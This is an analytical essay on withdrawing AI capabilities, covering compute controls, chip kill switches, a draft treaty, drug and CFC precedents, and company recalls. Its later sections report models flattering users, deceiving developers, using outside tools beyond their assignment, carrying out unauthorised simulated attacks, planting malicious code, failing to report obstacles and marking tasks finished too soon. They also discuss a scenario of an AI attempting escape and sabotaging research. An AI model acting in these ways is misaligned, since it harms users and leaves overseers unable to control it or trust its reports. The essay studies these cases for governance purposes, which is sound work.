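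On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites the companies' own warnings about the danger. If the nonprofits won everything they asked for, the order would bind five companies and apply to future models. Abilities that only those five can offer would stop improving until somebody else caught up, which has recently taken the best open-weight models a few months.

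### Acting through computing power

Large clusters of chips are harder to hide than files. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They describe computing power as detectable, countable and possible to withhold, and note that very few companies can make the most advanced chips. Proposals to govern AI through computing power differ mainly in the size of model they could stop.

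Training runs can be roughly compared in chip-years. The H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used in training. A chip-year here is the roughly 1.25 × 10^22 operations it does in a year at 40 per cent of that speed. The training figures for GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 are Epoch AI's estimates. The figure for Stable Diffusion is based on the 150,000 hours on older chips that its developers reported, and assumes that those chips also ran at 40 per cent of their top speed.

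| | Training operations | Chip-years |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 5,300 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 460 |
| Stable Diffusion, first version | 7 × 10^22 | 5 |

#### Licensing large data centres

If a government required a licence for any data centre with more than 1,000 H100s or their equivalent, an unlicensed centre just under the limit would need more than five years to train a model on the scale of GPT-5. The rule would therefore work well against models of that size. But the same centre would need under six months to train one on the scale of Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5. To stop such a run from finishing within a year, the limit would have to fall below 460 chips, and it would have to keep falling as training methods improved. Rules based on training compute have the same problem. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training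 took more than 10^25 operations, and Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took fewer.

Licences would do less to stop people from running models that already exist. One server with eight H100s can run a trillion-parameter model for a small group, and no plausible licensing limit would cover it. Serving millions of people takes thousands of chips, so a government could use licences to end mass access to a model that large. But it could do little about models of 120 billion parameters or fewer, which need no data centre.

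#### Switches in the chips

*Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), from the Center for a New American Security, describes chips that would work fully only with a valid digital licence. A regulator would renew the licence periodically, and if it refused, the chip would slow down or stop, wherever it was. RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp and colleagues, 2024) discusses another design, which would limit how many chips can exchange data at high speed. Owners could use small groups of chips freely but could not join them into a cluster large enough to train a leading model.

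Of these tools, only an expiring licence could stop a private copy of a large model from running. It would have to be built into the chip from the start, or into software that the owner could not remove, and most chips already sold lack it. If the world's computing power doubled every year, chips sold before such a rule would make up only a sixteenth of the total after four years, but they could still run everything they run now until they wore out. Owners who physically hold a chip may also find ways to disable the licence. Nvidia opposes the idea, and said in August 2025 that its chips should not have kill switches, partly because hackers could use them too.

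Such a switch could work on models of around a trillion parameters, because they need data-centre chips to run at a useful speed. To cover models below about 120 billion parameters, governments would also have to put the switch in gaming cards and personal computers. That would give some authority the power to disable the personal devices of hundreds of millions of people, which is far more intrusive than what the proposals call for.

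#### The treaty drafted at MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superhuman AI to be catastrophic, has published the most detailed draft of an international agreement. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the US and China. Its members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Clusters with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to be in declared facilities open to inspectors. The agreement would also ban research that makes training much more efficient, since more efficient training would weaken the limits.

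These thresholds are far lower than those in any existing law. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the 10^24 ceiling, so a secret cluster under the size limit could not train a model on the scale of Kimi K2.5, let alone GPT-5. It could train one on the scale of the first Stable Diffusion in about four months. The 16 chips have 1,280 GB of memory, enough to hold two compressed copies of Kimi K2.5.

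The treaty could therefore hold back new models of nearly every size that matters for advanced abilities, while leaving a small group with the hardware to run today's models. This fits the aim of Scher and colleagues, who intend the treaty to preserve access to current AI applications that are safe. They argue that it would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in 2025, but concede that the political will was missing. For an existing capability, the treaty would mainly prevent people from replacing lost copies with better models. In the notation used earlier, it would stop *S* from gaining stronger members but would not remove those that already score above θ.

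### How far "near-impossible" is justified

Ending all access to a capability is nearly impossible once somebody has published the weights of a model that has it and people can run that model on their own machines. In 2026 this covers models of up to about 120 billion parameters. If a consumer graphics card can still run models as good as the leading models of a year earlier, as Epoch AI found in 2025, most of what the best AI could do in 2025 can no longer be withdrawn. No government has tried to recover private copies of a general-purpose model, so this conclusion rests on how easily people can copy and hide files, and on cases such as WizardLM-2 and Civitai, where far more limited removals failed.

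If the US, China and the other countries with large data centres acted together, they could close most of the public services that host an open-weight model of about a trillion parameters. They could not stop an organisation with a copy and one server from running the model privately, unless the server's chips could be disabled remotely. Without China's cooperation, the public services would survive too, since Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models.

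A government can withdraw a capability that only hosted closed models have by ordering a few companies to act, as the US may briefly have done with Anthropic's best hacking models in June. The order has to come before a developer publishes the weights of a model with the same capability. The first closed model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network came 111 days before the deadline for publishing the weights of an open model that could also complete it.

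Reducing access to a capability is much easier than ending it completely. App stores can keep nudifier apps out, payment companies can make a site delete 50,000 models, and each obstacle will deter some people who would have used a tool on impulse. Reducing access helps when the harm grows with the number of users, as it does with fake nudes. It helps much less with a capability such as designing a pathogen, because one skilled person with one surviving copy of a model could be enough to cause the harm.

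## What do withdrawals of drugs, chemicals and weapons show?

No government has yet removed an AI capability that many providers offered, so the best evidence on what might happen comes from other fields. In 2004 the drug company Merck stopped selling the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx), and regulators had to decide whether similar drugs should also be withdrawn. In 2010 Purdue Pharma replaced its opioid painkiller OxyContin with a version that is harder to abuse. An international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, ended nearly all production of the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that were destroying the ozone layer. Nobody has withdrawn nuclear weapons, but the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that the world could lose the ability to make them.

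| | Vioxx and its class | Original OxyContin | CFCs | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | one for each of the newer drugs | one | five in the US, similarly few in other rich countries | nine states |
| Substitutes | more than 20 similar drugs | other opioids, including heroin | few in 1987, many by the mid-1990s | none with the same effect |
| Check on compliance | pharmacy sales | pharmacy sales | national reports, trade controls, air samples | inspections of nuclear material |
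| Time taken | days for Vioxx, six months for a ruling on the class | 16 months until the old pill had almost gone | 8 years in rich countries, 22 worldwide | unfinished |
| Result | two drugs went, the class stayed with warnings | users moved to other opioids | production almost ended | about 12,000 warheads remain |

### One painkiller or the whole class?

Merck withdrew the painkiller rofecoxib on 30 September 2004. A long trial had just shown that patients taking it had about twice the risk of a heart attack, stroke or similar event as patients taking a placebo. Merck was the only maker, so its decision took the drug off the market, and roughly two million users had to find another painkiller.

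Patients taking rofecoxib had plenty of alternatives. It is a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), like ibuprofen and naproxen, and one of the newer COX-2 inhibitors, which companies developed to cause less stomach bleeding. Pfizer sold two other COX-2 inhibitors in the US, celecoxib (Celebrex) and valdecoxib (Bextra). Switching to one of these would remove the danger if it came from rofecoxib alone, but not if it came from the way all these drugs work.

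Jenkins and Seligman (2005), two officials of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), weighed the evidence in *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*. In the main trials below, a ratio of 2 means that patients on the drug had heart attacks, strokes and related deaths at twice the rate of the comparison group. Lumiracoxib and etoricoxib were COX-2 inhibitors that the FDA had not approved.

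| Drug | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Rofecoxib | placebo | about 2 |
| Rofecoxib, double dose | naproxen | about 2 |
| Celecoxib, first trial | placebo | 2.5 at the lower dose, 3.4 at the higher |
| Celecoxib, nearly identical trial | placebo | 1.1 |
| Celecoxib | ibuprofen and diclofenac | no difference |
| Valdecoxib, after heart surgery | placebo | about 2 |
| Lumiracoxib | naproxen | 1.44, not significant |
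| Lumiracoxib | ibuprofen | 0.79, not significant |
| Etoricoxib | diclofenac | 1.07, not significant |

Jenkins and Seligman concluded that all three approved COX-2 inhibitors raised the risk compared with a placebo, but the trials were too inconsistent to show which was worst. They also noted that large trials had found COX-2 inhibitors about as risky as two older drugs, ibuprofen and diclofenac, so those two were probably riskier than a placebo too. Nobody had tested this directly, because companies had never run long placebo trials of most of the older drugs.

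Decades on the market had not shown that the older drugs were safe for the heart. Heart attacks are common, so doctors who report suspicious cases one at a time cannot detect a small increase. Jenkins and Seligman decided to assume a "class effect", a risk common to all NSAIDs except aspirin, until better trials showed otherwise. They warned that patients who switched from a COX-2 inhibitor to an older drug might not reduce their risk at all.

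The evidence for this assumption was weaker than the word "class" suggests. Only one comparison, the double dose of rofecoxib against naproxen, had shown a clear difference between a new drug and an old one, and naproxen might have been an exception among the older drugs. The boundary of the class was also partly a choice, because COX-2 inhibitors and older NSAIDs overlap in how strongly they act on the COX-2 enzyme. European regulators drew it more narrowly than the FDA did. According to the French drug bulletin Prescrire, they barred all COX-2 inhibitors for patients with heart disease or a past stroke. The FDA asked for a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, on every prescription NSAID.

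The FDA assumed that every drug in the class carried the heart risk, so that risk was no reason to remove one drug and keep the others. Jenkins and Seligman recommended withdrawing valdecoxib because of a separate risk, severe skin reactions that doctors could not predict and that had been linked to seven reported deaths. Valdecoxib had no proven advantage to offset this risk, and patients would lose little because more than 20 other NSAIDs were on sale. On 7 April 2005 the FDA asked Pfizer to withdraw the drug, and Pfizer suspended sales. Celecoxib stayed on the market because the officials judged that its benefits outweighed the risk for well-chosen patients. An advisory committee had voted 31 to 1 to keep celecoxib and 17 to 13 to keep valdecoxib. Managed Healthcare Executive's *FDA advisory committees recommend marketing COX-2 inhibitors, black box warning* notes a report that ten of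 the voting members had recently consulted for the manufacturers.

The substitutes thus helped to justify withdrawing valdecoxib, but nobody proposed withdrawing all the NSAIDs. Patients needed some drug for pain, and Jenkins and Seligman wanted doctors to keep a range of them because people may respond differently. Patients and doctors had to choose between celecoxib and its substitutes for 11 years before the PRECISION trial of about 24,000 patients found, in 2016, that moderate doses of celecoxib were no worse for the heart than naproxen or ibuprofen.

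### What happened when OxyContin became harder to abuse

Each OxyContin pill released a large dose of the opioid oxycodone over 12 hours, but people who crushed the pill could get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 Purdue, the only maker, stopped shipping the original and sold only a version that was hard to crush or dissolve. Pharmacies still had old stock, but by December 2011 the original made up 0.6 per cent of OxyContin prescriptions.

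The change happened everywhere in the US at the same time as other measures against opioid abuse, so a simple comparison of deaths before and after cannot isolate its effect. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states instead. In surveys from 2004 to 2009, the share of people who had misused OxyContin in the past year ranged from 0.26 per cent in Illinois to 1.15 per cent in Rhode Island. If the new pill pushed people towards heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most in the states where misuse had been most common. Their basic equation was

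*Y*(*s*, *t*) = *A*(*s*) + *G*(*t*) + *D*(*t*) · *M*(*s*) + error,

where *Y*(*s*, *t*) is heroin deaths per 100,000 people in state *s* and year *t*. *A*(*s*) absorbs lasting differences between states, *G*(*t*) absorbs changes that affected the whole country, and *M*(*s*) is the state's early rate of OxyContin misuse. *D*(*t*) measures how much more heroin deaths had changed since 2009 for each extra percentage point of early misuse.

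*D*(*t*) was close to zero in every year before the reformulation and rose from 2011. With more controls in the equation, the estimated difference by 2013 was 2.5 extra heroin deaths per 100,000 for each percentage point of early misuse. OxyContin misuse had fallen by about 0.8 points for each point of early misuse. Dividing 2.5 by 0.8 gives the main result, about 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 for each percentage-point fall in misuse.

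Heroin deaths per head rose by 101 per cent between 2010 and 2013. Alpert and colleagues estimate that they would have risen by only 21 per cent without the reformulation of OxyContin, which would make the reformulation responsible for up to 80 per cent of the growth. This estimate is less certain than the comparison between states because it extrapolates to a state with no OxyContin misuse, and no such state existed. They found no net reduction in overdose deaths, though their estimates of the total were imprecise. They also note that the new pill might prevent some people from starting to misuse opioids, a benefit that might not appear in three years of data.

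Two later studies found that people switched drugs, but they differ on which drugs people switched to. Alpert and colleagues could not separate OxyContin from other oxycodone in the sales records. Zhang and Guth (2021), in *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited*, used newly released data on every pain pill sold in the US, which identified the manufacturer. OxyContin made up only 3 per cent of oxycodone pills from 2006 to 2012, or about 20 per cent when adjusted for its higher doses. They estimate that generic oxycodone replaced 68 per cent of the lost OxyContin sales in metropolitan areas with high OxyContin misuse. Heroin deaths later rose most where generic oxycodone, rather than OxyContin, had been common, and the reformulation had no overall effect on heroin or opioid deaths. When they left out generic oxycodone, they reproduced the earlier finding.

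Graham, de New and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation*, studied Opana ER, another legal substitute that people could crush. Its growth offset about 41 per cent of the national decline in OxyContin by January 2012. Opana ER's maker introduced a crush-resistant version in February 2012, and states that had used a lot of the crushable version saw a further move to heroin. Graham and colleagues estimate that heroin deaths would have grown by up to a third less between 2009 and 2016 if crushable Opana ER had become unavailable in 2010.

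Graham and colleagues accept that the OxyContin change pushed people towards heroin, but Zhang and Guth do not. Sales records provide stronger evidence that people moved to other prescription opioids. This evidence weakens any estimate that treats heroin as the only alternative. Either way, Purdue's complete withdrawal of a dangerous product brought little or no benefit, because people who wanted an opioid could find another, and some of the alternatives were more dangerous than the original.

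### How the Montreal Protocol removed a class of chemicals

CFCs cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosols and cleaned electronic parts. They are stable and safe to breathe, but high in the atmosphere they release chlorine that destroys ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. In September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve production of the main CFCs by the late 1990s. After they tightened the treaty in 1990 and 1992, rich countries had to stop production by the end of 1995 and developing countries by 2010, with exemptions for a few uses such as asthma inhalers.

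The treaty was easier to enforce because few companies made CFCs. The US had five producers, and the largest, DuPont, supplied about a quarter of the world market. Governments could count the output of a few large chemical plants instead of inspecting every refrigerator. The same companies also expected to sell the replacements, so a ban could benefit them if it also bound their competitors.

Some substitutes for CFCs were not ready when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. DuPont had largely stopped researching replacements around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed in 1986, when regulation looked likely. In March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. The prospect of a ban thus helped create the substitutes that made a stricter ban acceptable.

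Trade penalties discouraged countries from staying outside the Montreal Protocol. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members, then stop selling to them, and later stop importing products such as refrigerators that contained them. A country that hoped to take over the banned business would have lost most of its customers. South Korea, which exported cars and appliances, joined in 1992. Rich members also set up a fund to help poorer ones pay for the change. By 2009, every member of the United Nations had joined.

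Each country reports what it produces, imports and exports, but scientists can check the total by measuring CFCs in the air. In 2018, scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that emissions of CFC-11, used to make insulating foam, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other researchers traced around half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions were falling again by 2019.

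The treaty also defined the class of chemicals in a measurable way. It rates each chemical by how much ozone a kilogram destroys compared with a kilogram of CFC-11, and limits each country's total on that scale. This is much firmer than a capability threshold θ, since a skilled user can't make a chemical more destructive the way they can make a model more capable. But the scale measures only ozone loss. Many of the replacements were hydrofluorocarbons, which do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut those as well.

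People kept their refrigerators throughout. If cooling is the capability, the treaty left it in place and withdrew one family of products that provided it. The treaty is the best precedent for removing a fault that many products share, but a poor one for removing an ability that people want to keep.

### Could the world forget how to build nuclear weapons?

The nuclear case is the only one of the four in which the ability itself is the danger. South Africa gave up its arsenal by dismantling its six bombs around 1990, and international inspectors then checked its records and its stock of enriched uranium. Other states kept their weapons, much as rivals keep their models when one developer withdraws its own.

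MacKenzie and Spinardi considered whether nuclear weapons could be withdrawn as a class. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definitions of explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge can be recorded in documents or computer files and spread without personal contact. Tacit knowledge has not been written down, and perhaps cannot be, so people acquire it mainly by working with those who have it. If weapon design depends on tacit knowledge, and everyone stops designing weapons for long enough, that knowledge will disappear as the last designers retire and die. A state that wanted the bomb would then have to reinvent it, which would take longer than following old plans, and in this limited sense the world would have "uninvented" nuclear weapons.

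They supported this with the history of the first bombs. In a 1995 article in The Independent, they recalled that the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller against going to the Los Alamos laboratory because he thought bomb design was not a hard enough problem. The laboratory grew to thousands of people, and much of their work was engineering that the physicists had not expected to be so difficult. The Soviet Union had detailed information from spies, and Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, yet both took longer than the US to build a bomb. These delays are imperfect evidence, because both countries also had to build plants to make plutonium.

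The US stopped making Fogbank, a secret material used in some warheads, around 1989. When it needed more in the 2000s, the new batches did not work properly at first. Engineers eventually found that an impurity in the old process had been essential, though the original workers had not known this.

A 1960s experiment suggests the opposite. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources. They produced a plutonium design that the laboratory's experts considered credible. But they never had to build it, and much of the tacit knowledge is needed for construction.

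The writer Jonathan Schell argued that nobody can erase the knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* quotes Ford, who accepts that this may be true but thinks that relearning weapon design after a long absence can be "terribly hard". These views are compatible, since a state could still have the documents but need years to turn them into a weapon. That time might shrink, though, because modern computers can do calculations that occupied whole teams in 1945, and because everyone now knows that the bomb works.

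Knowledge is only one of the requirements for building a nuclear weapon. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists others, including enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants and a place to test. International inspectors concentrate on the materials, which they can weigh and measure. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats disarmament as "unmaking" a system of materials, skills and institutions, which includes losing tacit knowledge.

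Another objection is that people can abandon a technology without forgetting it. Common Dreams' *Not Stuck With Nuclear Weapons* gives the example of Teller's proposal to dig seaports with hydrogen bombs, which people abandoned although anyone can still read about it. This is a good answer to the claim that every invention is permanent, but it works best for technologies that nobody wants, and nuclear states still think their weapons are useful.

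### What carries over to AI

A hosted model is easier to withdraw than any of these products. Its developer can act alone, as Merck and Purdue could, and its users have no old stock to finish. The OxyContin case is a reason to watch where those users go next. Someone who loses a hosted model with strong safeguards may turn to an open-weight model with few, such as GLM-5.2. The comparison has limits, because most AI users are not addicted and don't want to do anything harmful, but it fits the small group who want a dangerous capability and will go to some trouble to get it.

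Published weights are harder to withdraw than any of the four. Patients use up pills, refrigerators leak or wear out, and warheads need regular maintenance. A file of weights costs almost nothing to copy and works as well after ten years as when it was new. Copying it also leaves little trace, and no air sample would reveal that someone was running it at home. Schell's view of nuclear knowledge therefore fits published weights better than the Montreal precedent does.

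MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument offers less hope for withdrawing existing AI models than for withdrawing bombs. Someone who downloads a model needs none of the skill that went into training it, because the weights already contain the result. A state with bomb plans still has to enrich uranium and machine the parts, while a person with the weights needs only a suitable computer and free software. The argument applies better to training new models, which depends on experience that researchers pass on in person. If every large laboratory stopped for a generation, some of that experience would be lost. But the published methods and old models would remain, and AI systems that already write most of the leading laboratories' code could help a newcomer recover what was lost.

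Advanced chips are the part of AI that most resembles CFCs and enriched uranium. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and a few manufacturers, led by TSMC in Taiwan, make nearly all the most advanced chips. A coalition that included them could count chips at the factory and refuse to sell to countries that stayed outside, as members of the Montreal Protocol did with CFCs. This supports using the protocol as a precedent for controls on computing power, at least for models that need large data centres.

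The members of the Montreal Protocol, however, were offering their citizens another way to keep food cold. A coalition that used its control of chips to end an AI capability would be asking people to do without it. Chip companies would lose sales with no replacement to sell, and every member would be tempted to keep the capability for itself. The precedent is stronger if the aim is to remove a fault that many models share and let developers sell corrected ones. This would require models without the fault, and, as with the NSAIDs, it can be hard to establish whether a substitute is safer.

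All these cases concern things that people already used. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists valuable technologies that the world has slowed or avoided over safety or ethics, including human cloning, geoengineering and the genetic modification of humans. She notes that many countries barely pursue human genetic modification, although they have no explicit agreement against it and it might make them more competitive. Her examples count against the idea that economic pressure makes every technology inevitable. But few people depended on these technologies when the restrictions began, and no one could download them. The examples therefore support acting before a capability is on sale, when there are no users to switch and no copies to recover.

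## Will a developer recall its own model while rivals keep theirs on sale?

Merck withdrew rofecoxib in 2004 while Pfizer went on selling similar drugs. An AI developer that finds a danger in its own model can also withdraw it while rivals keep selling theirs, but it will face the objection that its users would move to a rival's model that is about as dangerous. On this view, the recall would leave the world no safer, and the careful company would lose money and influence to less careful ones.

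In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI progress. But recalling a model is a much smaller step than slowing research, and the competitive objection to it is weaker.

### When the objection is right

Suppose customers give a model *n* tasks a month, and each task causes an average harm of *h*(*m*). After a recall, a share *r* of the tasks goes to rivals' models, which cause *h*(*b*) per task, and a share *k* goes to the developer's own older model, which causes *h*(*o*). People do the remaining tasks without AI. The recall then reduces harm each month by

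*n* · [*h*(*m*) − *r* · *h*(*b*) − *k* · *h*(*o*)].

People who say that rivals will offer the same capability anyway are claiming that a recall would prevent almost no accidents. Suppose a model handles a million tasks a month, and after a recall 30 per cent of them go to rivals' models, 65 per cent to the developer's older model and 5 per cent to people working without AI. If every model causes accidents in 10 tasks out of 1,000, the recall cuts monthly accidents only from 10,000 to 9,500. If the recalled model causes 10 per 1,000 but the rivals' models cause 4 and the older model 2, the recall cuts monthly accidents from 10,000 to 2,500.

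The objection is strong when the danger is misuse that any model allows. Someone who wants a working exploit will keep trying models until one writes it. Recalling Fable 5 could not keep the exploit in Amazon's report from such a person, because at least eight other models could write it.

Recalling a model does more to prevent misuse when the model is well ahead of its rivals. Attackers then have no equal substitute until a rival catches up, and defenders can use that time to fix the flaws that the model would have helped attackers exploit. But customers also pay most for a model with no equal, so its developer has the strongest commercial reason to keep selling it.

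The objection is weak when the danger lies in the model's own conduct, such as deceiving users or taking actions they did not authorise. The people at risk are then ordinary customers who aren't looking for a dangerous model, and a recall protects them unless the replacement has the same fault. Many would probably go back to the developer's older model, as the Sonnet launches suggest, which would also limit the revenue the developer loses.

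### The careful company's influence

The loss of influence is harder to dismiss. RogerDearnaley explained the reasoning in a comment on StanislavKrym's (2026) post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Suppose a company thinks advanced AI has about an 80 per cent chance of going well if the company builds it quickly, but only 60 per cent if somebody else does. Stopping alone is then a bad choice, even for a company that considers a 20 per cent chance of disaster appalling.

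With the same figures, a recall looks quite different from stopping. If recalling one model lowers the company's chance of reaching advanced AI first from 50 to 45 per cent, the overall chance of a good outcome falls from 70 to 69 per cent. The recall is worthwhile if it removes more than one percentage point of risk in some other way, which is plausible if the model has been deceiving the people who work with it.

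These numbers are illustrative, and every company can tell itself that it is the careful one. Karpf (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* about Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had called for the industry to slow down. Karpf accepts that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is currently winning it and asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

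Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that good conduct can benefit a company. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had drawn them to Anthropic. Those companies, he writes, almost always become more interested in the practice once a few recruits have told them. If he is right, a company that recalls a model could gain staff and lead its rivals to do the same. However, his evidence is an account of his own company's hiring, and a recall mostly affects customers, who may value it less than recruits would.

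### Would an escape attempt be enough?

In an August 2024 essay called *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?*, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, imagined a company whose models do almost all of its research, and whose staff catch one of them in an unmistakable attempt to escape. Some staff would want to stop using the model. But the company would lose an enormous amount of work while its competitors caught up, and colleagues who wanted to carry on could explain the attempt away as a one-off. Shlegeris doubted that the evidence would be enough to make the company stop.

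His scenario is mainly about models used inside the company, so the pressure comes entirely from the race, not from customers moving to a rival. Recalling such a model from the public could therefore leave most of the danger in place, because the model would still be doing the company's research.

A model caught trying to escape may not help a company compete, because it may be sabotaging the work behind the company's next product. That is a good reason to stop using it even if rivals keep selling theirs, but only for managers who believe the evidence, and Shlegeris expects them to argue about the evidence.

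Another reply is that the company can go back to its previous model instead of stopping all AI work, so it loses the difference between two models that may be only months apart. In Shlegeris's scenario, even that loss could be large, because a few months' progress might greatly speed up the research. The previous model might also have the same aims but be worse at acting on them.

Developers have also paused work on weaker evidence than an escape attempt. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this perhaps the first public case of a leading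 developer slowing a model specifically over hacking concerns.

OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August, while still holding back some smaller experiments, and released the model as GPT-6 Astra in September. The pause counts against the idea that competition always overrides caution. But it was short and ended once OpenAI had put new safeguards in place, so it does not show whether a company would give up a model for good.

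### Two decisions at OpenAI

The clearest case of a developer recalling its own model because of how it behaved is OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update, and the company gave up relatively little by doing so. The update, released on 25 April 2025 when GPT-4o was the main model in ChatGPT, made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had started using customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, and it thought this had weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

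The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Late on Sunday 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about a day.

OpenAI gave up very little by withdrawing the faulty version. The older version had been in service the week before, so customers knew it and their software already worked with it. Customers could avoid the faulty version without leaving ChatGPT, and hardly anyone could have come to depend on that version in three days. A rival that kept its own chatbot on sale therefore had little to gain.

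The case of GPT-6.1 Astra was more serious, but it was not a recall because OpenAI had not yet released the model. On 28 September 2026 the company confirmed that it had abandoned the planned October launch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026). Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation and for telling users what work it had done. The Wall Street Journal had reported earlier that day that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that it also used outside tools and services to go beyond its assignment without asking permission.

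Again, a recent model was already in service. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and the smaller GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before. Customers lost an improvement they had not yet received, and no one had to rewrite software. OpenAI also kept the most expensive part of its work, because it planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model. A base model is the product of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

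The decision still had drawbacks for OpenAI. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, points out that it came a day before the company's developer conference, and that some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic. Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right choice but that no private company should be making it, since Anthropic might exploit the delay and the companies further behind have a strong incentive to rush out their own models.

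Also on 28 September, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson quotes the institute's findings that the model invented identities to deceive software developers and planted malicious code. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but the institute's Robert Kirk said it also attacked targets that the model itself had described as real.

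OpenAI thus cancelled a model that had no customers while another model that also had worrying test results stayed on sale. The results are not directly comparable, because OpenAI and the institute ran different tests. But recalling GPT-6 Astra would have sent paying customers back to an older generation of models, whereas cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra only denied them a better version they had been expecting. The cancellation therefore does not show that OpenAI would have recalled the same model a month after launch.

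The replacement came out about seven weeks later. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers complained that the models got stuck in unproductive loops and marked tasks as finished too soon. OpenAI thought some of the testers had missed last-minute improvements, according to the same report.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. This is similar to one of the faults that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its programming tool, substantially reduce the omissions. The delay seems to have brought an improvement in one of the two areas that worried Jain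 and a mixed result in the other.

### What the companies' rules say about rivals

The largest developers publish safety frameworks that set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and which safeguards a model with those capabilities must have. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all stated in theirs, in some form, that their duties depend on what competitors do.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to lower its requirements for a dangerous capability if another developer releases a model with that capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

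Google DeepMind was vaguer in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025. It argued that some safeguards do society much less good unless every relevant developer adopts them, and wrote that its own adoption "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It gave no test for deciding when that condition had failed.

In a note to its Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to regulate. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, went further and dropped the policy's central promise to stop training more powerful models whenever adequate safeguards were missing. Time magazine reported that the company would still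 delay development if it both was leading AI development and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

| Framework | When the company may relax its rules | Limits on doing so |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | a rival releases a dangerous capability without comparable safeguards | overall risk must not rise meaningfully, OpenAI must say so publicly and stay stricter than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | other developers do not adopt similar protocols | none stated |
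| Anthropic, May 2025 | a rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic must acknowledge the risk and lobby for regulation |
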